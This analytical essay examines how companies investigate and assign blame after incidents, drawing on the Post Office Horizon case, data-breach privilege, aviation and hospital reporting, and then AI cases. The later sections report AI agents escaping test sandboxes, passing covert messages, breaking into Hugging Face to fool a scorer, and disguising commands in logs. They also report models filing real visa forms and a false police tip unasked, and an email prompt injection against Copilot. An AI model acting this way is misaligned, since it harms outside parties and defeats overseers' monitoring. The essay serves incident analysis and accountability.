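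No regulator was responsible for checking Horizon's reliability. The evidence came out largely because 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. A public inquiry followed, led by Sir Wyn Williams. The first volume of his report, published in July 2025, concluded that some Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make mistakes, yet the Post Office had maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate.

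The Horizon case differs from a car crash in ways that probably made things worse. Nobody could see a false shortfall happen, and each subpostmaster had only their own branch's figures. Some say the helpline told them that nobody else was having trouble. The Post Office also bought its software from a supplier, while Uber, Cruise and Tesla had developed their own. The closest parallel in AI may be a business that buys an AI system, holds its staff responsible for the system's output and leaves the logs with the supplier.

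### The cases that became famous

These four accidents are well known because somebody eventually investigated beyond the first explanation. The sample therefore excludes cases in which a company blamed an operator, stopped investigating and was never challenged, which are the cases where blame did most to prevent further investigation. It also excludes routine cases in which a company blamed an operator but still checked the software and fixed a fault without attracting attention.

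Publicity also changes how companies behave. Uber and Cruise made their fixes while suspended and under press scrutiny, so those fixes are little evidence of how companies handle routine minor collisions. Evidence from before an accident is less affected by publicity, because nobody at Uber knew in 2017 that federal investigators would one day ask how many operator videos the company had checked. Uber's failure to record checks that found no problem and Horizon's lack of a way to dispute a shortfall are therefore better evidence of ordinary practice than anything the companies did under public scrutiny.

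A fairer sample would come from closed files. An outside engineer could randomly select a few hundred from a developer's incident database, half blamed on a person and half on the system, and replay the logs without knowing which was blamed. If the engineer found overlooked software faults much more often in the files that blamed a person, that would be good evidence that blaming a person had cut investigations short. Comparing how many files in each group had no usable log would also be informative.

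## What practitioners report, and industries that separate blame from learning

Outsiders rarely see a developer's incident files, but researchers can ask people who write similar files what they leave out. The most thorough such study is about data breaches. Although the hacker is the main wrongdoer in a breach, customers can sue the hacked company for careless security, so anything an investigator writes about the company's mistakes may reach a plaintiff's lawyer.

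### Breach investigations that end without a report

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They spoke to lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how a hacker got in.

US law gives companies two main ways to keep an investigation confidential. Attorney-client privilege covers communications with a lawyer, including those of an expert the lawyer hires to help give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because someone expected a lawsuit. A report written to help engineers improve their network serves an ordinary business purpose, so a court may decide that neither protection applies. Lawyers therefore hire the investigators themselves, define what they will study, and often discourage them from writing down their conclusions.

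None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged a final written report, and about half told investigators by default not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the client's security had been good. One ordered full reports only when the hackers had taken no personal information, because a lawsuit was then unlikely. Written reports therefore disproportionately cover the incidents that reflect best on the company.

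Fear of lawsuits also affects repairs. One lawyer described investigators who had nine ideas for improving a client's security. If the report listed all nine, the client adopted three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the report would be evidence of negligence. He told investigators to leave such ideas out. Many lawyers said advice over the phone was good enough, but an investigator pointed out that a client who has to block 7,000 internet addresses needs the list in writing. Investigators added that IT departments use written recommendations to get funding from senior managers.

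The lawyers had some reasonable complaints. Investigators' recommendations can be boilerplate that advertises their other services, and early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive concluded that the hackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that the breach had started earlier.

A 2020 ruling made Capital One, a bank, hand over the forensic report on its data breach. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is one lawyer's account of how his practice changed. He said he commissioned written reports about 75 percent of the time before the ruling and went without one at least 75 percent of the time afterwards. This is one person's recollection, but others described the same change.

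Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They recruited partly from insurers' lists of approved law firms, and the lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to oppose written reports. They didn't interview companies' general counsel. They also suspect that some lawyers exaggerate the danger, because the promise of confidentiality puts lawyers in charge of investigations. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and few of the lawsuits reach discovery. Still, the practice has lasted. In its guidance *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), the law firm Debevoise tells companies that there is "still a path" to keeping such investigations confidential.

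Fear of creating evidence had much less effect on testing before a breach. Some lawyers toned down alarming assessments, and one asked the testers never to finalize a terrible one. But most interviewees thought companies would test anyway, because preventing a breach mattered far more than avoiding an awkward document. This counts against the strongest form of Ramakrishnan's argument that fear of evidence stops companies from investigating risk. The finding may not fully apply to AI, because a company that tests its own network is protecting itself, whereas an AI developer may be testing for harm to strangers.

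The study also found that the report does get written under the payment card industry's rules. A company that loses card data must let a certified investigator examine the breach and share the findings with the industry's standards council, and the company can't avoid creating that record by hiring a lawyer.

### From hacked companies to AI developers

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, two of the researchers, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), expect the same thing to happen if AI developers face more liability. Developers would buy insurance, and insurers would struggle to tell safe systems from dangerous ones. Cyber insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays no less. These insurers may also avoid collecting details of an incident if a plaintiff could obtain them. In a second essay, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety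 Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers would help developers limit their liability, perhaps by bringing in lawyers early, without making the systems much safer. They want the law to require incident reports directly.

They make an exception for automated vehicles, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study. Little had changed for other AI systems by May 2026, when Wolff wrote in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) that nobody collected or disclosed data on AI harms in a standard form. She thought disclosure rules could let insurers price a wider range of risks.

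Anaesthesia is a good counterexample, because doctors there learned from malpractice claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits a project that pooled these claims with helping to cause a sharp fall in deaths, though the paper's lead author works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the comparison. From the mid-1980s, anaesthetists read insurers' files on finished cases to see what had gone wrong. In a 1989 analysis of 1,175 claims, reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. Blood-oxygen monitors were already spreading by then, so the project was not the only cause of the fall. But the files existed because patients had sued, and doctors could study them candidly because the cases were over.

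Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think careful documentation helps protect responsible developers from lawsuits. They cite research in which judges, attorneys and insurers said that good records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can reduce its liability. They also point to the standard for aircraft software, which requires manufacturers to document the whole development process so regulators can audit it.

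Different recordkeeping requirements help reconcile this with the breach study. A nuclear operator or aircraft manufacturer has to keep extensive records whatever its lawyers think, so its best course is to keep good ones, whereas a hacked company can usually choose whether to have a report written.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

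The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began to receive the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all use the scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the reporter, then remove the names and return a dated receipt.

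The receipt is valuable because the FAA offers a safe harbour to people who report. It can still find, from other evidence, that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years.
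- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached, so it protects pilots who report near misses but not those who report accidents. If the same rule applied to the late brake at the red light, an operator who stopped the car just in time could report freely, but the ordinary rules of fault would apply after a collision.

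Many airlines routinely analyse data from their aircraft's recorders. Under a separate rule, the FAA won't use data from an approved programme of this kind to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

NASA sends warnings to the FAA, manufacturers and airports, and publishes reports in a database that anyone can search. Its researchers found that more than 70 percent of the early reports involved a failure to pass on information. That work contributed to the training in which airline crews learn to question one another. But reporting a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In November 2018, after the first of two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX and four months before the second, a captain used the system to complain that the flight manual was badly inadequate.

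Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show whether flying is getting safer, or how many reports pilots would have filed without the safe harbour. A better test is Denmark, where a 2001 law required aviation staff to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Most of the increase must have come from events that controllers hadn't previously reported. Reports of aircraft flying too close together, probably the fairer comparison, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Even this doesn't isolate the effect of removing blame, because the same law made it an offence not to report.

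### Hospitals: fear is only part of the problem

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send accounts of errors to a patient safety organisation, a federally approved body that analyses them and gives advice. A plaintiff generally can't obtain those accounts or the analysis. The patient's medical record and documents the hospital keeps for other purposes stay available, so a hospital can't hide an existing record by sending a copy to the organisation.

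The act applied to the whole country at once, and hospitals chose whether to take part, so it offers no clean comparison. Other evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits isn't the main reason harm goes unreported. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospitals' internal systems captured only 14 percent of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Administrators said that staff hadn't thought of most of the unreported harm as something to report. In a 2006 survey of doctors and nurses in South Australia, the most common complaint about reporting was a lack of feedback.

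Comparing countries also gives little support to the argument that fear of lawsuits discourages openness. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and in Canada, where patients sue less often. The two groups had similar attitudes to and experience of telling patients about errors. But the survey relied on doctors' accounts of their own honesty, and it covered what they told patients, not what hospitals recorded. The risk managers in Schwartz's malpractice study were closer to hospital records, and they did credit confidentiality laws with some of their hospitals' openness.

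The inspector general's finding suggests that AI developers might inexpensively get more incidents reported by defining them clearly or having the car report them automatically. An operator who has come to expect late braking may no longer see it as an incident, and a promise of immunity won't make him report it.

### Device problem or use problem

Some medical devices already use machine learning, for example to read mammograms or analyse heart rhythms. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, including those that result from user error. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause serious harm if they happened again. A report doesn't count as an admission that the device was to blame. A manufacturer must file even if it thinks the doctor was at fault, though its report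 can say so.

In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues examined 266 such reports from 2015 to 2021 and classed 93 percent as problems with the device and 7 percent as problems with how somebody used it. If manufacturers were routinely shifting blame to users, one would expect a higher share of use problems. Use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to have harmed someone, although that may partly reflect what gets reported, since people may not report a harmless mistake but a device can flag its own faults.

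The two categories hide much of the detail about what caused an event. In 82 percent of the events, the main contributor was the data going into the device, such as a poor image. The scanner or the person who positioned the patient may have caused the poor image, and the software may have failed to reject it. Similarly, someone with chest pain might trust a reassuring result from a home heart monitor that can't detect heart attacks. An analyst who classifies this as a use problem and stops there won't check whether the wording on the screen caused the mistake.

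The reports probably also miss many plain errors by the algorithm. If software overlooks a tumour and the radiologist finds it, nothing visibly goes wrong, and the radiologist moves on to the next scan. Such near misses are very useful to learn from, but they go unrecorded unless somebody compares the software's answer with the radiologist's.

### How companies answer in public

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, is modelled on aviation databases. Its editors hoped that developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) would add their own explanations. Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the database in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Only five were official responses from a developer or deployer, and none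 explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

Other companies replied only when journalists or regulators asked, and they often blamed a user or a third party. When *Sports Illustrated* faced accusations of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. After a hospital found that software for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could adjust it to their own practice, which may have been true but didn't explain the error rate.

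Knowing which company was responsible made little difference to whether it responded. One organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Microsoft published a blog post when its chatbot Tay insulted the public, but it opened an investigation when another of its products harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies when another business had deployed the companies' own language models.

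Blame for an AI failure can fall on the developer or the user. Journalists tended to blame Tesla when its cars hit parked emergency vehicles while on Autopilot, but people who filed legal citations invented by AI took the consequences themselves. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of reported responses to AI incidents, describes a Utah attorney who filed a brief with case law that ChatGPT made up. He had to pay his opponent's legal fees, refund his client and donate $1,000 to charity, and his firm dismissed the law clerk who had prepared the brief.

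The database is a poor guide to what companies do internally. A company that says nothing in public may still have replayed every log, and the database relies on English-language news and a few active editors. But it does show that very few companies volunteer an account that other developers could learn from.

### Who loses when a report is secret

A privilege that keeps safety reports out of court also prevents injured people from using them as evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how hard such evidence already is to get. Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. When some of them sued and asked how its decision rules worked, the contractors who built it claimed that the rules were trade secrets, and the state agency objected that checking the contractors' emails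 for privileged material would cost $1.5 million. The court rejected the cost objection. Individual officials argued that MiDAS, rather than any human, was responsible, which would also have narrowed what the plaintiffs could demand to see. A new privilege would give defendants in such cases another reason to withhold evidence.

A broad privilege could also protect careless companies. Schwarcz and colleagues oppose earlier proposals to extend privilege to security work done before a breach. They warn that companies might involve consultants in routine work, such as keeping computer logs, just to make it confidential. They also see little benefit, because fear of lawsuits wasn't preventing much of this work.

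The proposal would instead protect a company's response to a breach whether or not a lawyer was involved, and the company could share its findings with insurers or regulators without losing the protection. In exchange, it would have to publish specified technical evidence about the breach, which plaintiffs could use. This is meant to let companies investigate breaches thoroughly while still giving them a reason to take security seriously beforehand. Victims might not lose much, since lawyers already stop many breach reports from being written.

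The bargain works best if facts and analysis are easy to separate. The braking log from the car at the red light is a fact, and its maker should have to hand it over. The maker's engineers may then replay the log with earlier braking and find that the cars no longer collide. This replay is analysis, so the new protection would keep it secret, even though it may be the best evidence the injured passenger could have. Her own expert could repeat it only with access to the maker's software. The bargain would therefore have to give claimants something like the secure access that Ezell and colleagues recommend for incident investigators.

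Openness about errors may also carry less legal risk than lawyers fear. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study covered only one hospital system, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not have caused the drop, but no surge in claims followed it.

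### What aviation has that frontier AI lacks

Some people who want better data on AI have looked to aviation as a model. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, host a two-track incident database modelled on NASA's system. Trout and colleagues also want NIST to host a voluntary, anonymous database, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Others have proposed safe harbours for AI developers.

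But aviation's system relies on conditions that AI developers don't share. Hundreds of airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, so a fault that one crew reports is probably present in many other fleets. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each model differs from its rivals and may be replaced within months. The developers' customers are the closest match to airlines. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a bank and a hospital may well depend on the same one. A database of customer reports could reveal a fault in a shared model even if its developer stayed silent.

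Pilots also have a personal reason to report, because the safe harbour protects their licence from suspension by the FAA. Engineers at AI companies have no such licence. They are more likely to fear their employer or a lawsuit against it, and NASA's system offers no protection against either. A similar system for AI would need to protect engineers' jobs to attract many reports. Pilots are also on board when something goes wrong, so they have a safety incentive that a reporting system can't reproduce.

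The largest gap between aviation and AI is in investigation. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can take the recorders, examine the wreckage and question the manufacturer. The FAA can then order every airline to make a repair. AI has no equivalent body for most incidents, and Richards and colleagues give this as a reason why the AI Incident Database depends on journalists. NASA's system collects the near misses that such investigations don't cover, but it cannot compel a manufacturer to explain why its software failed. With an AI database of the same design, the public would learn more about what users saw, but the developer would still decide whether to look for the cause.

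## Incidents involving language models and AI agents

When a chatbot or agent causes harm, its developer can usually offer one of four explanations: someone misused the system, someone gave it the wrong permissions, someone designed a poor test, or the model itself behaved badly. Several are often true at once, so the developer can pick an accurate explanation and leave the others unexamined, much as a carmaker can when another driver has run a red light.

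### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to compete with Google. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they say this "made proper safety testing impossible". The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, also lists as defendants unnamed employees who allegedly approved the shortened tests and unnamed investors who allegedly pressed for an early launch. The lawyers say they will add the names when they learn them, and they are most likely to find them in OpenAI's own records.

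OpenAI defended its testing in reply and also blamed the user. In a court filing quoted by Futurism, it attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, the company says he broke its terms by getting around its safety features, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told PC Gamer that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

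OpenAI had a reason to value its records in this case because it blamed the user. Only the transcripts can show that ChatGPT told Raine to seek help or that he evaded its safeguards, and OpenAI gave the court the full set under seal. The family's lawyers rely on the same conversations and say that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages about self-harm rose tenfold.

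The transcripts are much less useful for working out what OpenAI should repair. The lawyers blame the increase on a change of 12 February 2025, when OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of forbidden content and told the model to take extra care instead. An investigator can't separate the effect of a new instruction from a user's own decline by reading only that user's chats. She would need a dated record of every change to the model's instructions, which Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping, and would then have to compare many users' conversations before and after the change. OpenAI could make that comparison, but it doesn't need it to argue that one user broke its terms.

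A chat log also cannot show whether OpenAI tested the model for long enough. Judging that requires the original test plan, the dates and the results. OpenAI is relying on its testing as a defence, which gives the family's lawyers a strong argument for demanding those documents. The theory that negligence cases bring out information would predict this.

### An outage that Amazon called user error

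In December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

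Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the outage had affected only a tool that customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second such outage at AWS. In Amazon's view, any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the mistake, but pointed out that an AI agent had made it.

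Both accounts can be true, because the permissions explain how the agent was able to delete the environment but not why it chose to. To find out why, an engineer would look at what the agent had been asked to do, what information it had about who was using the environment, and whether it considered a smaller change. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Amazon studied the agent's decision as well as its permissions.

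After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. Until then, the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator with no such review, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. This review would probably have prevented the outage, whoever was at fault. But if Kiro deletes things too readily, Amazon's review does not protect other companies that use the tool without one.

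Amazon had a reputation to protect when it blamed the user, because it was urging its own engineers to use Kiro, its AI agent, and wanted others to trust it. Liability can't explain the choice, since Amazon built the agent, employed the engineers and ran the service, and would bear much the same loss either way. A company can have a motive to blame the operator even when a court is unlikely to be involved.

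A later episode suggests how this can affect internal records. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. An internal document for a review meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the reporting, and Fortune (2026) adds that CNBC also reported the deletion.

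Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error, but said its systems had allowed the error to spread too far and that it had updated its guidance.

If Amazon is right, the deletion may simply have corrected a mistake. But Amazon's answer covered one week's incidents, while the deleted phrase described a pattern over several months. To check for such a pattern, a company has to mark every change as AI-assisted or not and compare the failure rates. If it marked only the changes that caused trouble, it would have the same problem as Uber, which recorded its checks on operators only when it caught somebody breaking a rule. Removing the category from a review document also makes it less likely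 that anyone will ask for the comparison.

### Two companies and one break-in

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. By then, KQED reports, Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

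OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

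OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the company discovered its own involvement. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The companies made the connection by comparing the evidence each held. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

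OpenAI had received several earlier warnings, a point that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also makes.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
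| 27 June | An alert that they traced to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using a software server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of that server, after agents had overloaded it | Took the server offline, removed exposed credentials and blocked the weakness |
| 7 July | | Restarted the cyber tests |

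OpenAI now says that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its account does not suggest that staff missed them because they were blaming somebody else. In July, staff treated the agents' activity as a server security problem and repaired the server. Studying the agents' conduct would have been more useful, since the agents built a new message board within a day of the restart. The incident label was again too coarse, but this time no dispute over fault caused the problem.

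After the attack, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that a coalition of US states had written to OpenAI demanding transparency. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena about OpenAI's oversight and safeguards. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The earlier warnings, which OpenAI itself had published, are likely to be important evidence for that claim.

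That counts against Ramakrishnan's prediction that fear of liability will keep developers quiet. But OpenAI had little chance of staying silent, because Hugging Face had published a detailed account on 29 July and the states were already asking questions. OpenAI also describes the outside experts it used, including the security company CrowdStrike, as "retained to assist counsel". Hacked companies make the same arrangement when they want an investigation to stay confidential. OpenAI still published a long report, but outsiders can't tell what else the experts told the lawyers.

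Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompt it had given the agents. Readers need it to judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents to stay within the test. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish both what their engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The article adds that Europe's existing reporting duty may not cover a model that was never on the market.

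### What METR was allowed to examine

OpenAI also invited three outside researchers, who spent six days at its offices. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

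Their most useful finding concerns the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. They mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's public summary gives a similar account of many of the agents. The difference affects the fix, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them. Investigators needed the agents' reasoning to establish this motive, because a record of which systems the agents entered would not have shown it.

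The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had previously proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a fair question, because some of the test's tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

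But the agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, and how well the company had investigated. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the researchers also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims. The public therefore has independent evidence about the test and the agents, but relies mostly on OpenAI's account of its own staff's decisions, which are the subject of California's lawsuit. The choice of questions can affect who looks responsible even when an investigation answers all of them accurately.

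OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the company removed nothing else important to its conclusions without an explanation in the text. METR wasn't paid, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It also says it was aware while drafting and editing that a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its findings, and its openness about this concern makes them easier to trust, but any investigator who depends on an invitation faces the same pressure.

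The records also had flaws. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately made it look as if they had run a different command. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and too readily adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing.

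Investigators also depend on staff who will talk to them. METR's team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

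The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The public evidence isn't enough to decide between the accounts. Even if OpenAI's is correct, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an outside investigator, and better logs would only partly make up for that.

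### Found months later

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several actions its models had taken during tests without being asked. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

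The practice form failed to load, and the model's permissions let it reach a live website. Anthropic could truthfully blame either, but neither explains why the model treated a real government service as an acceptable substitute for the form.

The months of delay probably have several causes. One is that the recipients had little reason to complain to an AI company. An incomplete visa application looks like the work of an applicant who gave up, and the police get false tips from people too. Hugging Face's staff knew they had been attacked, but an official looking at one unfinished form would not have known that a model sent it. A rule that makes an incident reportable only when an outsider alleges a fault would work badly for incidents like these.

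Developers also produce far more test transcripts than anyone can read. Tests usually measure whether the model completed the task, so a model that fails in an alarming way may get the same score as one that just gives up. Staff may not know to look for a type of behaviour until it contributes to an accident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its automated monitors, then searched millions of old training and test runs. It found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during one training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of them.

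In these cases the companies had the evidence but hadn't read it, which is closer to what Robbie Miller described at Uber than to deliberate ignorance. Weak liability may be part of the reason, since a company that expects no claim from a small, invisible harm gains little by paying someone to look for it. Fear of liability explains the delay much less well, because both companies searched once they understood the risk and published unflattering results.

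Developers can search old records only if they have kept them. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, the default retention period Ezell and colleagues report for its customers' data, it would have lost the record of the July tip before September. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers.

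### Logs that tell the explanations apart

Ezell and colleagues match each type of cause to the records that would reveal it. User prompts and the outside text an agent reads can expose problems in the agent's surroundings. The developer's instructions and change records can expose problems in the system. The agent's reasoning and actions are relevant to both kinds of problem and to the agent's own errors of judgment. The table applies their approach to the four explanations a developer might give.

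| Explanation | Records that would test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user's prompts, and any outside text the agent read | The request was innocent, and the agent chose the harmful step |
| Wrong permissions | Which tools and credentials the agent had, and who supplied each one | The agent found access that nobody had meant to give it |
| Poor test design | The task, any error messages, the scoring code, and how often models had solved it | The agent acts the same way on tasks that it can complete |
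| Model behaviour | Reasoning, actions, training changes, and reruns of the same version | A hostile instruction or a faulty tool is enough to explain what happened |

Many companies would have trouble filling in the row on permissions. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record whether a credential came from the user, from the developer or from an account that the agent created itself. Until early July, many of OpenAI's test runs shared a credential for the software server, so nobody could tell from a log of its use alone which agent had done what. OpenAI then removed that credential from new runs, but the agents built their next message board with requests that needed no credential. METR worked out which agents had written the messages by tracing them through the transcripts. The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action, so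 METR had to reconstruct those times.

Misuse can be just as hard to establish when the hostile instruction comes from a third party. In 2025, researchers found that an email containing hidden commands could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories don't show whether the model failed to distinguish the commands from the user's own or identified them as hostile and followed them anyway. Microsoft would need different repairs in the two cases. This distinction can also affect how an event is classified. According to Hoefer, if an adversary's instruction was the primary cause of an event, US guidance from October 2026 doesn't count it as a "control incident", in which an agent oversteps its limits.

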